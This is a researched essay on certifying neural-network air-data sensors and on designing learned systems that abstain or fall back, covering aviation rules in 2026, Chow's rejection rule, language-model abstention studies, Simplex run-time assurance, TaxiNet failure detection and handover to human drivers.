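The case for treating these sensors as ordinary software is better than the term "artificial intelligence" suggests. The network's weights no longer change after training, so an investigator could reproduce any output from a flight recording. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European standards group on aviation AI, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but that does not describe this network. Lerro and colleagues also consider the limit on the network's correction crucial when dealing with certification authorities.

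A small network also permits proofs that are impossible for a large one. If S is the logistic function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), its slope never exceeds ¼, so the correction cannot change with any input faster than a known amount:

|∂Δα / ∂x_i| ≤ ¼ × Σ_j |v_j × w_ji|

Engineers can calculate the right-hand side from the weights. It guarantees that the output has no sudden spike between two test points, which testing alone cannot do. Even here, testing every combination of ten values for each of the 16 inputs would mean running 10¹⁶ cases, which would take about 317 years at a million cases a second.

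These proofs do not show that the network's output is accurate. A smooth, bounded and repeatable network can still give an angle of attack that is two degrees wrong, which on an airliner in cruise is more than the margin to the stall warning. To check the angle, developers need measurements from the same conditions, and rare conditions are the most likely to be missing from their data.

Training makes this worse, because it minimises one error figure for all the data. Suppose a network has a typical error of 0.2 degrees in ordinary flight and 2 degrees in an unusual corner that supplies one reading in a thousand. The overall root-mean-square error is then:

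√(0.999 × 0.2² + 0.001 × 2²) = 0.21 degrees

Correcting errors in a corner of the flight envelope barely improves the training objective. Brandl and colleagues make the same point about MIDAS, warning that the local error can be unacceptable, and they traced most of the sensor's uncertainty to the network itself. MIDAS missed its specification in a region of slow, straight flight inside the zone that Piaggio had designated as primary. Brandl and colleagues suggested redefining the training set.

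The counter-view is therefore right about the code and the hardware, and a small fixed network is a much better candidate for certification than a system that keeps learning in flight. However, the counter-view does not solve the problem of the data.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

An applicant with such a sensor would find a good deal of guidance and few binding rules written for it.

| Document | Status |
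|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance |
| EASA's first rule proposal on AI (NPA 2025-07) | Consultation over, replies to comments pending |
| EASA's second proposal, by field of aviation | Not yet published |
| Industry standard ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting material and use cases for ED-324 | Drafts, due June 2027 |
| FAA guidance on machine learning | In development |

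EASA published the first of two proposals in November 2025 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act, to provide detailed specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. The second proposal is to apply these general requirements to particular fields of aviation. By September 2026, EASA had closed the consultation on the first proposal but had not yet answered the comments (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

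EASA's classification of AI systems is also awkward to apply to a sensor, because it sorts systems by their relationship with the people who use them. EASA explained the levels in a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization. Level 0 has no link to decisions, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 cooperates with one, and Level 3 may act with little or no human intervention. An angle of attack shown to a pilot looks like Level 1. The same angle fed to stall protection influences an automatic action, though the sensor makes no decision. For air data, the severity of a wrong value's effects is a better guide to how much proof to require.

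ED-324 is intended to give machine learning the kind of detailed process that DO-178C gives conventional software. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, formed a joint committee for it in 2019. In August 2025, the committee opened the draft to public comment and told the FAA in a briefing, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that it aimed to publish in June 2026. The target has since slipped by six months, and the use cases that would show applicants how to apply the standard will come after that.

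The FAA has not settled its policy either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American research project, finds uncertainty about how to use these technologies and certify them with confidence. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to align their approval of advanced technologies. This may eventually spare manufacturers from having to meet two sets of requirements.

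In the meantime, a regulator can approve a learned system through special conditions, which are requirements written for a design that the general rules do not cover. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that EASA was working on such conditions for large aircraft and that an AI system for detecting other traffic might be certified early in 2026 (quoted in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*). Continued safety assessment in service would support that approval. An air data applicant could follow the same route, but a false angle reading can directly affect the controls, while pilots have other ways to see an aircraft that a traffic display misses.

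### Checking, backing up, replacing

How much evidence a learned sensor needs depends heavily on what it is used for. The table assumes a large airliner whose vanes all give the same wrong angle once in ten million flight hours, a rate chosen for illustration.

| Use | When a network error becomes dangerous | Permitted error | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the vanes | When the vanes are wrong and the network misses it | 1 in 100 vane failures | 300 vane failures |
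| Backup after the vanes fail | During the rest of that flight, say five hours | 1 in 500 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Only source of the angle | At any time | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The first row repeats the calculation that Boeing's team made for crews, but for the network instead of the pilots. Developers can easily create the 300 vane failures by freezing the vane signals at chosen moments in recorded flights. This is only valid if the network's own inputs stay good when the vanes fail, which is doubtful in icing because the network needs pitot pressure.

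A checker can also raise false alarms. If each one removed the protections and regulators classed that as major, the limit would be one false alarm in 100,000 hours, and the developers would need 300,000 hours without a false alarm to show that the checker met the limit. A hundred airliners flying 3,000 hours a year could collect those hours in one year, with the checker running silently and disconnected from other systems. The recordings would include whatever weather those aircraft met, which partly answers the objection about rare conditions.

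EASA has shown interest in this use through a research project on using estimators, data-based methods or both to detect when several air data probes fail at once and agree with each other. The solutions must not make the full control law less available than it is now, which in effect limits false alarms. Of the three uses, checking looks the easiest to approve under current rules, because the vanes remain in place and the crew or the computers can ignore the network.

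The backup row's requirement looks almost as easy to meet, but its 1,500 hours should come from weather in which vanes fail. The research flights that measured ice crystals for the icing rules add up to only about 74 hours in storm clouds, at 400 knots. Regulators already accept estimates in this role, such as the equation-based speeds on the 787 and newer Airbus aircraft. A learned backup would be easiest to approve if it only drove a display or a warning. If it fed a stall protection, a wrong estimate could push the nose down. The computers could avoid that risk by dropping the protection, as they do now.

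The network cannot feasibly be the only source of the angle on a large airliner. For MIDAS, which has a looser target of one error in a million hours, the requirement would still be 3 million hours if nothing else could fail. Lerro and colleagues expect MIDAS to work alongside conventional sensors. A vane would supply independent evidence, which another copy of the network could not.

A network could more realistically work alone for sideslip. The MIDAS safety analysis lowers the severity of a wrong sideslip angle from catastrophic to major or minor if no safety-critical system uses the angle or the autopilot is off. It also suggests that authorities could relax the sideslip requirement for drones and some other aircraft, given suitable precautions. For a large aircraft, the limit for a major failure is 10⁻⁵ per hour, so 300,000 hours of good results would be enough, and a fleet of drones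 could fly them without passengers.

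## Learned systems that abstain or fall back

A regulator may accept a learned system more readily if something catches its errors. Designers of such systems have much the same choices as airliner designers. A model can abstain, withholding its output when that output is likely to be wrong. It can also hand control to a simpler system, or use a substitute for an input that appears unreliable.

| Response to doubtful data | In an airliner | In a learned system |
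|---|---|---|
| Drop the function | Alternate law without stall protection | The model declines to answer |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | Direct law, or the 787's secondary mode | A monitor switches to a controller that engineers have verified |
| Hand over to a person | The autopilot disconnects | The driver takes the wheel |
| Replace the input | Digital back-up speed | A satellite position instead of a camera estimate |
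| Carry on | Stall protection acting on frozen vanes | The model answers anyway |

### When abstaining costs less than an error

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should abstain. Let p be the chance that the system's best answer is right, E the cost of a wrong answer and A the cost of abstaining. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs (1 − p) × E on average, and abstaining always costs A, so the system should abstain when:

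(1 − p) × E > A, or 1 − p > A / E

A learned system should abstain when its chance of error exceeds the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. Suppose a wrong answer from a company's help desk software wastes 50 minutes, and passing the question to a colleague takes 10. The ratio is 0.2. At 70% confidence, answering wastes 0.3 × 50 = 15 minutes on average, so the software should pass the question on. At 90% confidence, answering wastes 5 minutes on average, so the software should answer.

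*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same ratio of 0.2 to point out that a system applying the rule only has to know whether its confidence is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. The rule also covers errors of different sizes, such as a speed that is wrong by 5 knots or by 50. In the version in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss exceeds the cost of abstaining.

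Under Chow's rule, the more harm abstaining does, the stronger the evidence of an error should be before a system abstains. Latching a reversion can increase that harm by making the reversion outlast the fault. On the 787 VH-VKE, 17 seconds of bad airspeed led to a diversion for this reason. A designer who latches a reversion should therefore also make it harder to trigger.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the abstention rule is optimal only if the system has the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. Most research on abstention is therefore about estimating confidence accurately.

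### Coverage and risk

For a system that can abstain, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system withholds its least confident answers first, each confidence cut-off gives one coverage and one risk, and these pairs form the risk–coverage curve. The table shows an invented system given 1,000 questions, with the help desk's costs.

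| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 300 | 30% | 15,000 |
| 600 | 60% | 60 | 10% | 7,000 |
| 200 | 20% | 4 | 2% | 8,200 |

The middle of these three cut-offs gives the lowest total penalty. Of the 400 least confident answers, 240 (60%) are wrong, well above the ratio of 0.2. Of the next 400, 56 (14%) are wrong, so withholding them adds more penalty than it removes. If the confidence scores carried no information, the risk curve would be flat at 30%.

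A low error rate can therefore mean good judgement or merely a lot of silence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. The fair comparison is at the same coverage, where a system can lower its risk in only two ways:

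Risk = (errors without abstaining − net errors corrected − errors withheld) / questions answered

Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong. If it withholds 40 answers and 30 of them are wrong, 10 of the 60 answers it gives are wrong, a risk of 17%. If training also corrects five of those errors, the risk falls to 8%, although the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

Zhang and colleagues used this split to compare two designs on three open language models and three sets of factual questions. One design trains the model to abstain, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The other leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that estimates confidence and withholds low-confidence answers. With a crude filter, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. A better filter, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings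 differ, raised this to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the model trained to abstain. The trained model still had a lower risk, but only because training had also made its answers more accurate.

The researchers then trained models for accuracy alone and filtered their outputs. At matched coverage, the average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than with abstention training, though this approach did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The owner can also adjust a filter's threshold, while a model trained to abstain has a fixed answer rate. The A330's flight control computers are this kind of filter, applied to the ADRs' outputs.

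### Language models that are told when to abstain

Ordinary tests discourage abstention. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than a blank earns. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring teaches models to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that confident falsehoods are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

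Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. Abstaining earns t points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. This is Chow's rule with A / E equal to 1 − t. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models follow this rule, using trivia questions and 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

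At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised abstention to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have increased it. The wording affected abstention, but the threshold had little effect, even when Moon stated the probability that the models' answer was correct.

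Moon also moved the decision outside the model. Software prompted the model to assess whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and applied the threshold.

| Threshold | Model decides: answered | Model decides: correct | Software decides: answered | Software decides: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
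| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The software answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, as it should. At 0.5 it clearly scored better, because it answered many more questions that were worth answering. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depended on the calibration questions resembling the test questions. When Moon calibrated the software on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about more obscure subjects, the software answered 29% of the second set at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than a system that never answers.

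Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than if they had never answered. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When researchers gave it a threshold, it put too little weight on its own confidence, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

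Training can teach a model to abstain without teaching it when to abstain. Moon trained one model to follow two thresholds, and at 0.75, a threshold it had not seen in training, it answered 1% of questions. Asking for a short reply raised this to more than 93%. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks about things that don't exist, the three models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that a separate selector raised coverage and lowered risk on one set of trivia questions, but does not claim reliable abstention on others.

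These studies support using a threshold outside the model rather than instructing the model to abstain. The threshold still has to be calibrated for the questions the system will receive, and Moon's and Zhang's studies mainly cover small models and short factual questions.

### A verified controller in reserve

A help desk can leave a question unanswered, but a moving aircraft needs a command at every moment. The usual design for that case is the Simplex architecture, devised by Lui Sha and colleagues. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts:

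- The complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally steers the system. Nobody has to prove it safe.
- The safety controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. It calculates its own command continuously.
- The monitor watches for an approaching violation of a safety limit.
- The switch passes on the complex controller's commands until the monitor objects, then the safety controller's.

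Run-time assurance is the general name for protecting a system this way while it operates, instead of proving beforehand that every part of it is safe. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777 has a complex main controller, and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The monitor must act before the aircraft reaches its limit, while the safety controller can still succeed. For example, an aircraft that has drifted while taxiing might be rolling at 5 metres per second with its nose 20 degrees off the centreline, and must stay within 10 metres of it. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it stops in 5² / (2 × 1) = 12.5 metres, moving 12.5 × sin 20° = 4.3 metres sideways. A one-second delay before braking adds 1.7 metres. The monitor therefore has to act by the time the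 aircraft is 4 metres from the centreline. At half the speed, the monitor could wait until the aircraft is about 8 metres away.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, for the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network steered the aircraft from camera images while conventional software estimated its position separately from satellite navigation, edge detection in the images, and inertial sensors. Another program commanded the aircraft to proceed normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, for instance on morning images only, and then ran it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened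 and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides show individual runs and give no failure rate.

Verifying the safety controller can be hard, too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes two groups of designers. The first rests the whole safety proof on the backup, monitor and switch. The second verifies none of the backup in advance, but checks each plan as the system runs and keeps the most recent safe plan ready. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such checks can replace verification of the backup. In their simulations, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without a collision, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This method works only where a computer can predict the outcome of a plan, which is easier for flight paths than for camera images. *Assuring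 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still relies on Simplex for the risk that remains after testing and verification.

### TaxiNet with a failure detector

The best-measured test of a learned fallback in aviation uses TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed for research on automatic taxiing. It uses an image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading relative to that line. A fixed formula then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Researchers were still using the task as a test case in September 2026.

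Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, added a monitor and a fallback to TaxiNet in a flight simulator. The aircraft was a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 metres per second. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They sampled about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud, and recorded how TaxiNet would steer in each.
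2. From these they calculated every starting state from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds. This took about 15 hours, against an estimated 70 days for simulating each run.
3. They labelled 240,000 images as safe or unsafe according to that calculation, and trained a second neural network, the failure detector, to tell them apart.
4. They tested the detector on evening images, having trained it only on morning and night ones, and included two runways it had never seen.

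The labels describe what happened to the aircraft, not how accurate TaxiNet's estimate was, and the two often differ. In some places the estimate was poor but the aircraft recovered, and in others a small error led it off the runway. One failure happened because TaxiNet mistook a stripe at the side of the runway for the centreline. At night the stripe was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied correctly.

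The detector estimates the probability of failure for each image and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The researchers used 40,000 held-out images to find the threshold that would catch 99.5% of the unsafe ones. That threshold was 1.9%, so the detector flags an image even if it rates the chance of failure at one in 50. By Chow's rule, this would be right if leaving the runway were about 53 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily.

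| Setting of the detector | Unsafe images caught | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 50% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Alarm at 1.9% | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Alarm level reset with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

The 99.5% guarantee holds only if new images resemble the ones used to set the level, and images from other runways did not. On one of the two unseen runways, at San Francisco in clear weather, the stricter setting caught 99.9% of unsafe images but judged only 72% of all images correctly, so most of its errors were false alarms.

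For each flagged image, the fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second. The share of starting states that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a reduction of 42%. An earlier version, in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), had reached 18.24% with a detector that caught fewer unsafe images. These percentages measure an area on a map of starting states, not how often an aircraft would be in one of them. From some starting states, the aircraft cannot stay on the runway because it begins close to the edge and faces it.

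The fallback was also weak. The system ran 25 times a second, so even if it flagged every image, the aircraft would lose only 0.25 metres per second each second and would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. Some of the improvement may only be a delay in reaching the edge. The slowing aircraft covers 37.5 metres in 10 seconds instead of 50, so if the researchers again looked only 10 seconds ahead, it may not have reached the edge yet.

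They also tried giving the steering formula a simulated satellite position instead of the camera's estimate whenever the detector raised an alarm, which shrank the set of failure states considerably. The simulated position had random errors of about a metre, drawn independently at each step, so they largely averaged out. Real satellite errors can persist for minutes, so the test was easier than real conditions.

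### Switching back

A system that has switched to its backup stays latched there unless it has a rule for returning. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the classic Simplex architecture, the safety controller stays in control forever once it takes over. Their version retrains the neural controller while the backup is in charge and then lets it resume control. They tested it on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas.

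The opposite fault is chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth. TaxiNet resumed control as soon as the detector classified a single image as safe. At 25 images a second, a detector that misses 0.8% of unsafe images would hand control back about every five seconds while the danger continued. This does little harm if the fallback only trims the speed, but if the two controllers steered differently, the aircraft would jerk each time control switched.

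Engineers usually prevent chattering by setting a stricter condition for returning to the learned system than for leaving it. They might require a full second of safe images, or a lower probability of failure than the one that raised the alarm. Boeing's patent for an extended normal mode similarly describes holding each fault for a few seconds. Such a delay removes brief errors but not lasting ones. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next 24. In the Collins demonstration, a separate check of whether the image resembled the training data helped determine when the network could resume after a slow or halt command.

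### Handing over to a person

Many automated cars use the driver as the fallback. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, compares experiments on takeover time, roughly the time from the car's request until the driver takes control. Average times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

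The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average takeover times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably professionals testing the cars and expecting trouble. Most of this research uses simulators, where takeover times can differ substantially from those in real cars. Takeover time also varies with the driver's age, the urgency of the situation, traffic and whatever else the driver was doing, so a car designed around the average would give some drivers too little time.

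Takeover time also measures only the first part of the task. The copilot of Air France 447 took the controls at once, and the aircraft still stalled. Similarly, a driver who takes the wheel within a second may not know why the automation disengaged.

The alternative is a minimal risk condition, a state the vehicle can reach without help, such as a stop at the roadside. The Collins halt command does this during taxiing. Stopping is not always safe, because a car can be hit from behind and an aircraft can block a runway on which another is about to land. The engineers therefore tried to avoid needless halts. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and the nearest equivalent is probably Airbus's newer autopilot mode that holds level flight without any air data.

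These two fallbacks also distinguish Level 3 from Level 4 in the standard classification of automated driving. At Level 3 the driver must take over on request, while at Level 4 the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. In Driverless' *A Fatal Airbus Crash Paints an Ugly Picture*, Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering at Columbia University, uses Air France 447 to argue that people cannot be trusted to take over safely. He agrees with the website that this makes Level 3 cars inherently more dangerous than Level 4 cars.

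An article in Breaking Defense treats the accident as a failed handoff between human and machine, and recommends retraining people and redesigning the software. *Flying Too High* (2024), an episode of Tim Harford's podcast *Cautionary Tales*, uses it to suggest that asking whether people or computers are better is the wrong question. *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) draws lessons from it for organisations.

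Open disagreement is rare, but a commenter in the forum thread *Air France Flight 447* argues that the autopilot was right to disconnect when it lost its airspeed data, and that the remedy is better training because software cannot anticipate situations that have never occurred. The commenter is right about the disconnection. This is compatible with Lipson's point, since an automatic system can be right to disconnect and still leave a person with a task they can't perform. The argument for training is doubtful for this flight, where the crew faced a situation they had not trained for and did not work out how to recover.

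Lipson's conclusion goes further than the accident allows, because crews in 13 similar events on A330s and A340s lost the same functions and landed safely. But pilots are selected and trained, work in pairs, and in cruise have minutes to respond instead of the seconds a driver has. Comparing pilots with drivers therefore supports his view of cars better than the accident alone does, because drivers have less of each advantage that saved those 13 crews.

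### Where the analogy fails

An airliner can compare measurements that depend on different physics, as the 787 does with its pitot probes and vanes. But a learned model's confidence usually comes from the same weights and input as its answer, so if the model has learned something false, its confidence can also be wrong. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), a learned taxiing system often mistook an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the centreline for the centreline and kept following it.

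Comparing copies of a model is an imperfect way to detect failure. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different starting weights and treated disagreement between them as a sign of failure. In some states all five agreed on a wrong answer, and in others they disagreed when the aircraft was in no danger. Three pitot probes in the same cloud can likewise agree on a wrong airspeed.

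A monitor can share the weaknesses of the system it checks. The failure detector and TaxiNet both used the camera, so fog or a dirty lens could make both fail. Both performed poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which caused errors in TaxiNet and did not appear in the detector's training images. The Collins monitors used three kinds of sensor, but they were not fully independent because the system corrected the satellite position with the camera's estimate and started the inertial estimate from whichever of the two was better. An error in the camera's estimate could therefore affect the other two.

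For a language model, the counterpart of a vane would be a source outside the model, such as a database or a calculation that another program can check. The filters in the studies by Zhang and Moon are separate from the model's decision to answer, but they still depend on its knowledge because they sample its answers or question it again. Moon also found that one model trained to abstain had apparently learned which questions are hard for models in general, rather than which ones it would get wrong itself. A second model trained the same way did show some knowledge of its own limits.

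Airliners very rarely lose valid airspeed data, whereas Moon's models, when forced to answer, were right on only 35% to 61% of questions. Frequent errors are bad for users, but they let a designer collect thousands of examples in an afternoon and measure how well a threshold works. The A330's designers, by contrast, had to reason about failures that almost nobody had seen.

The largest difference is in what each system can fall back on. Alternate law is an older, simpler way of flying that engineers certified along with the rest of the aircraft. Cofer asks whether one can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network they protect. Developers often choose a neural network because no simple program does the job, so there may be none to fall back on. TaxiNet avoids this problem because an aircraft on the ground can slow down, and a help desk avoids it because a colleague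 can take the question. If a network supplied the only angle of attack for stall protection in flight, neither option would exist, and the aircraft would have to fly safely without the protection.
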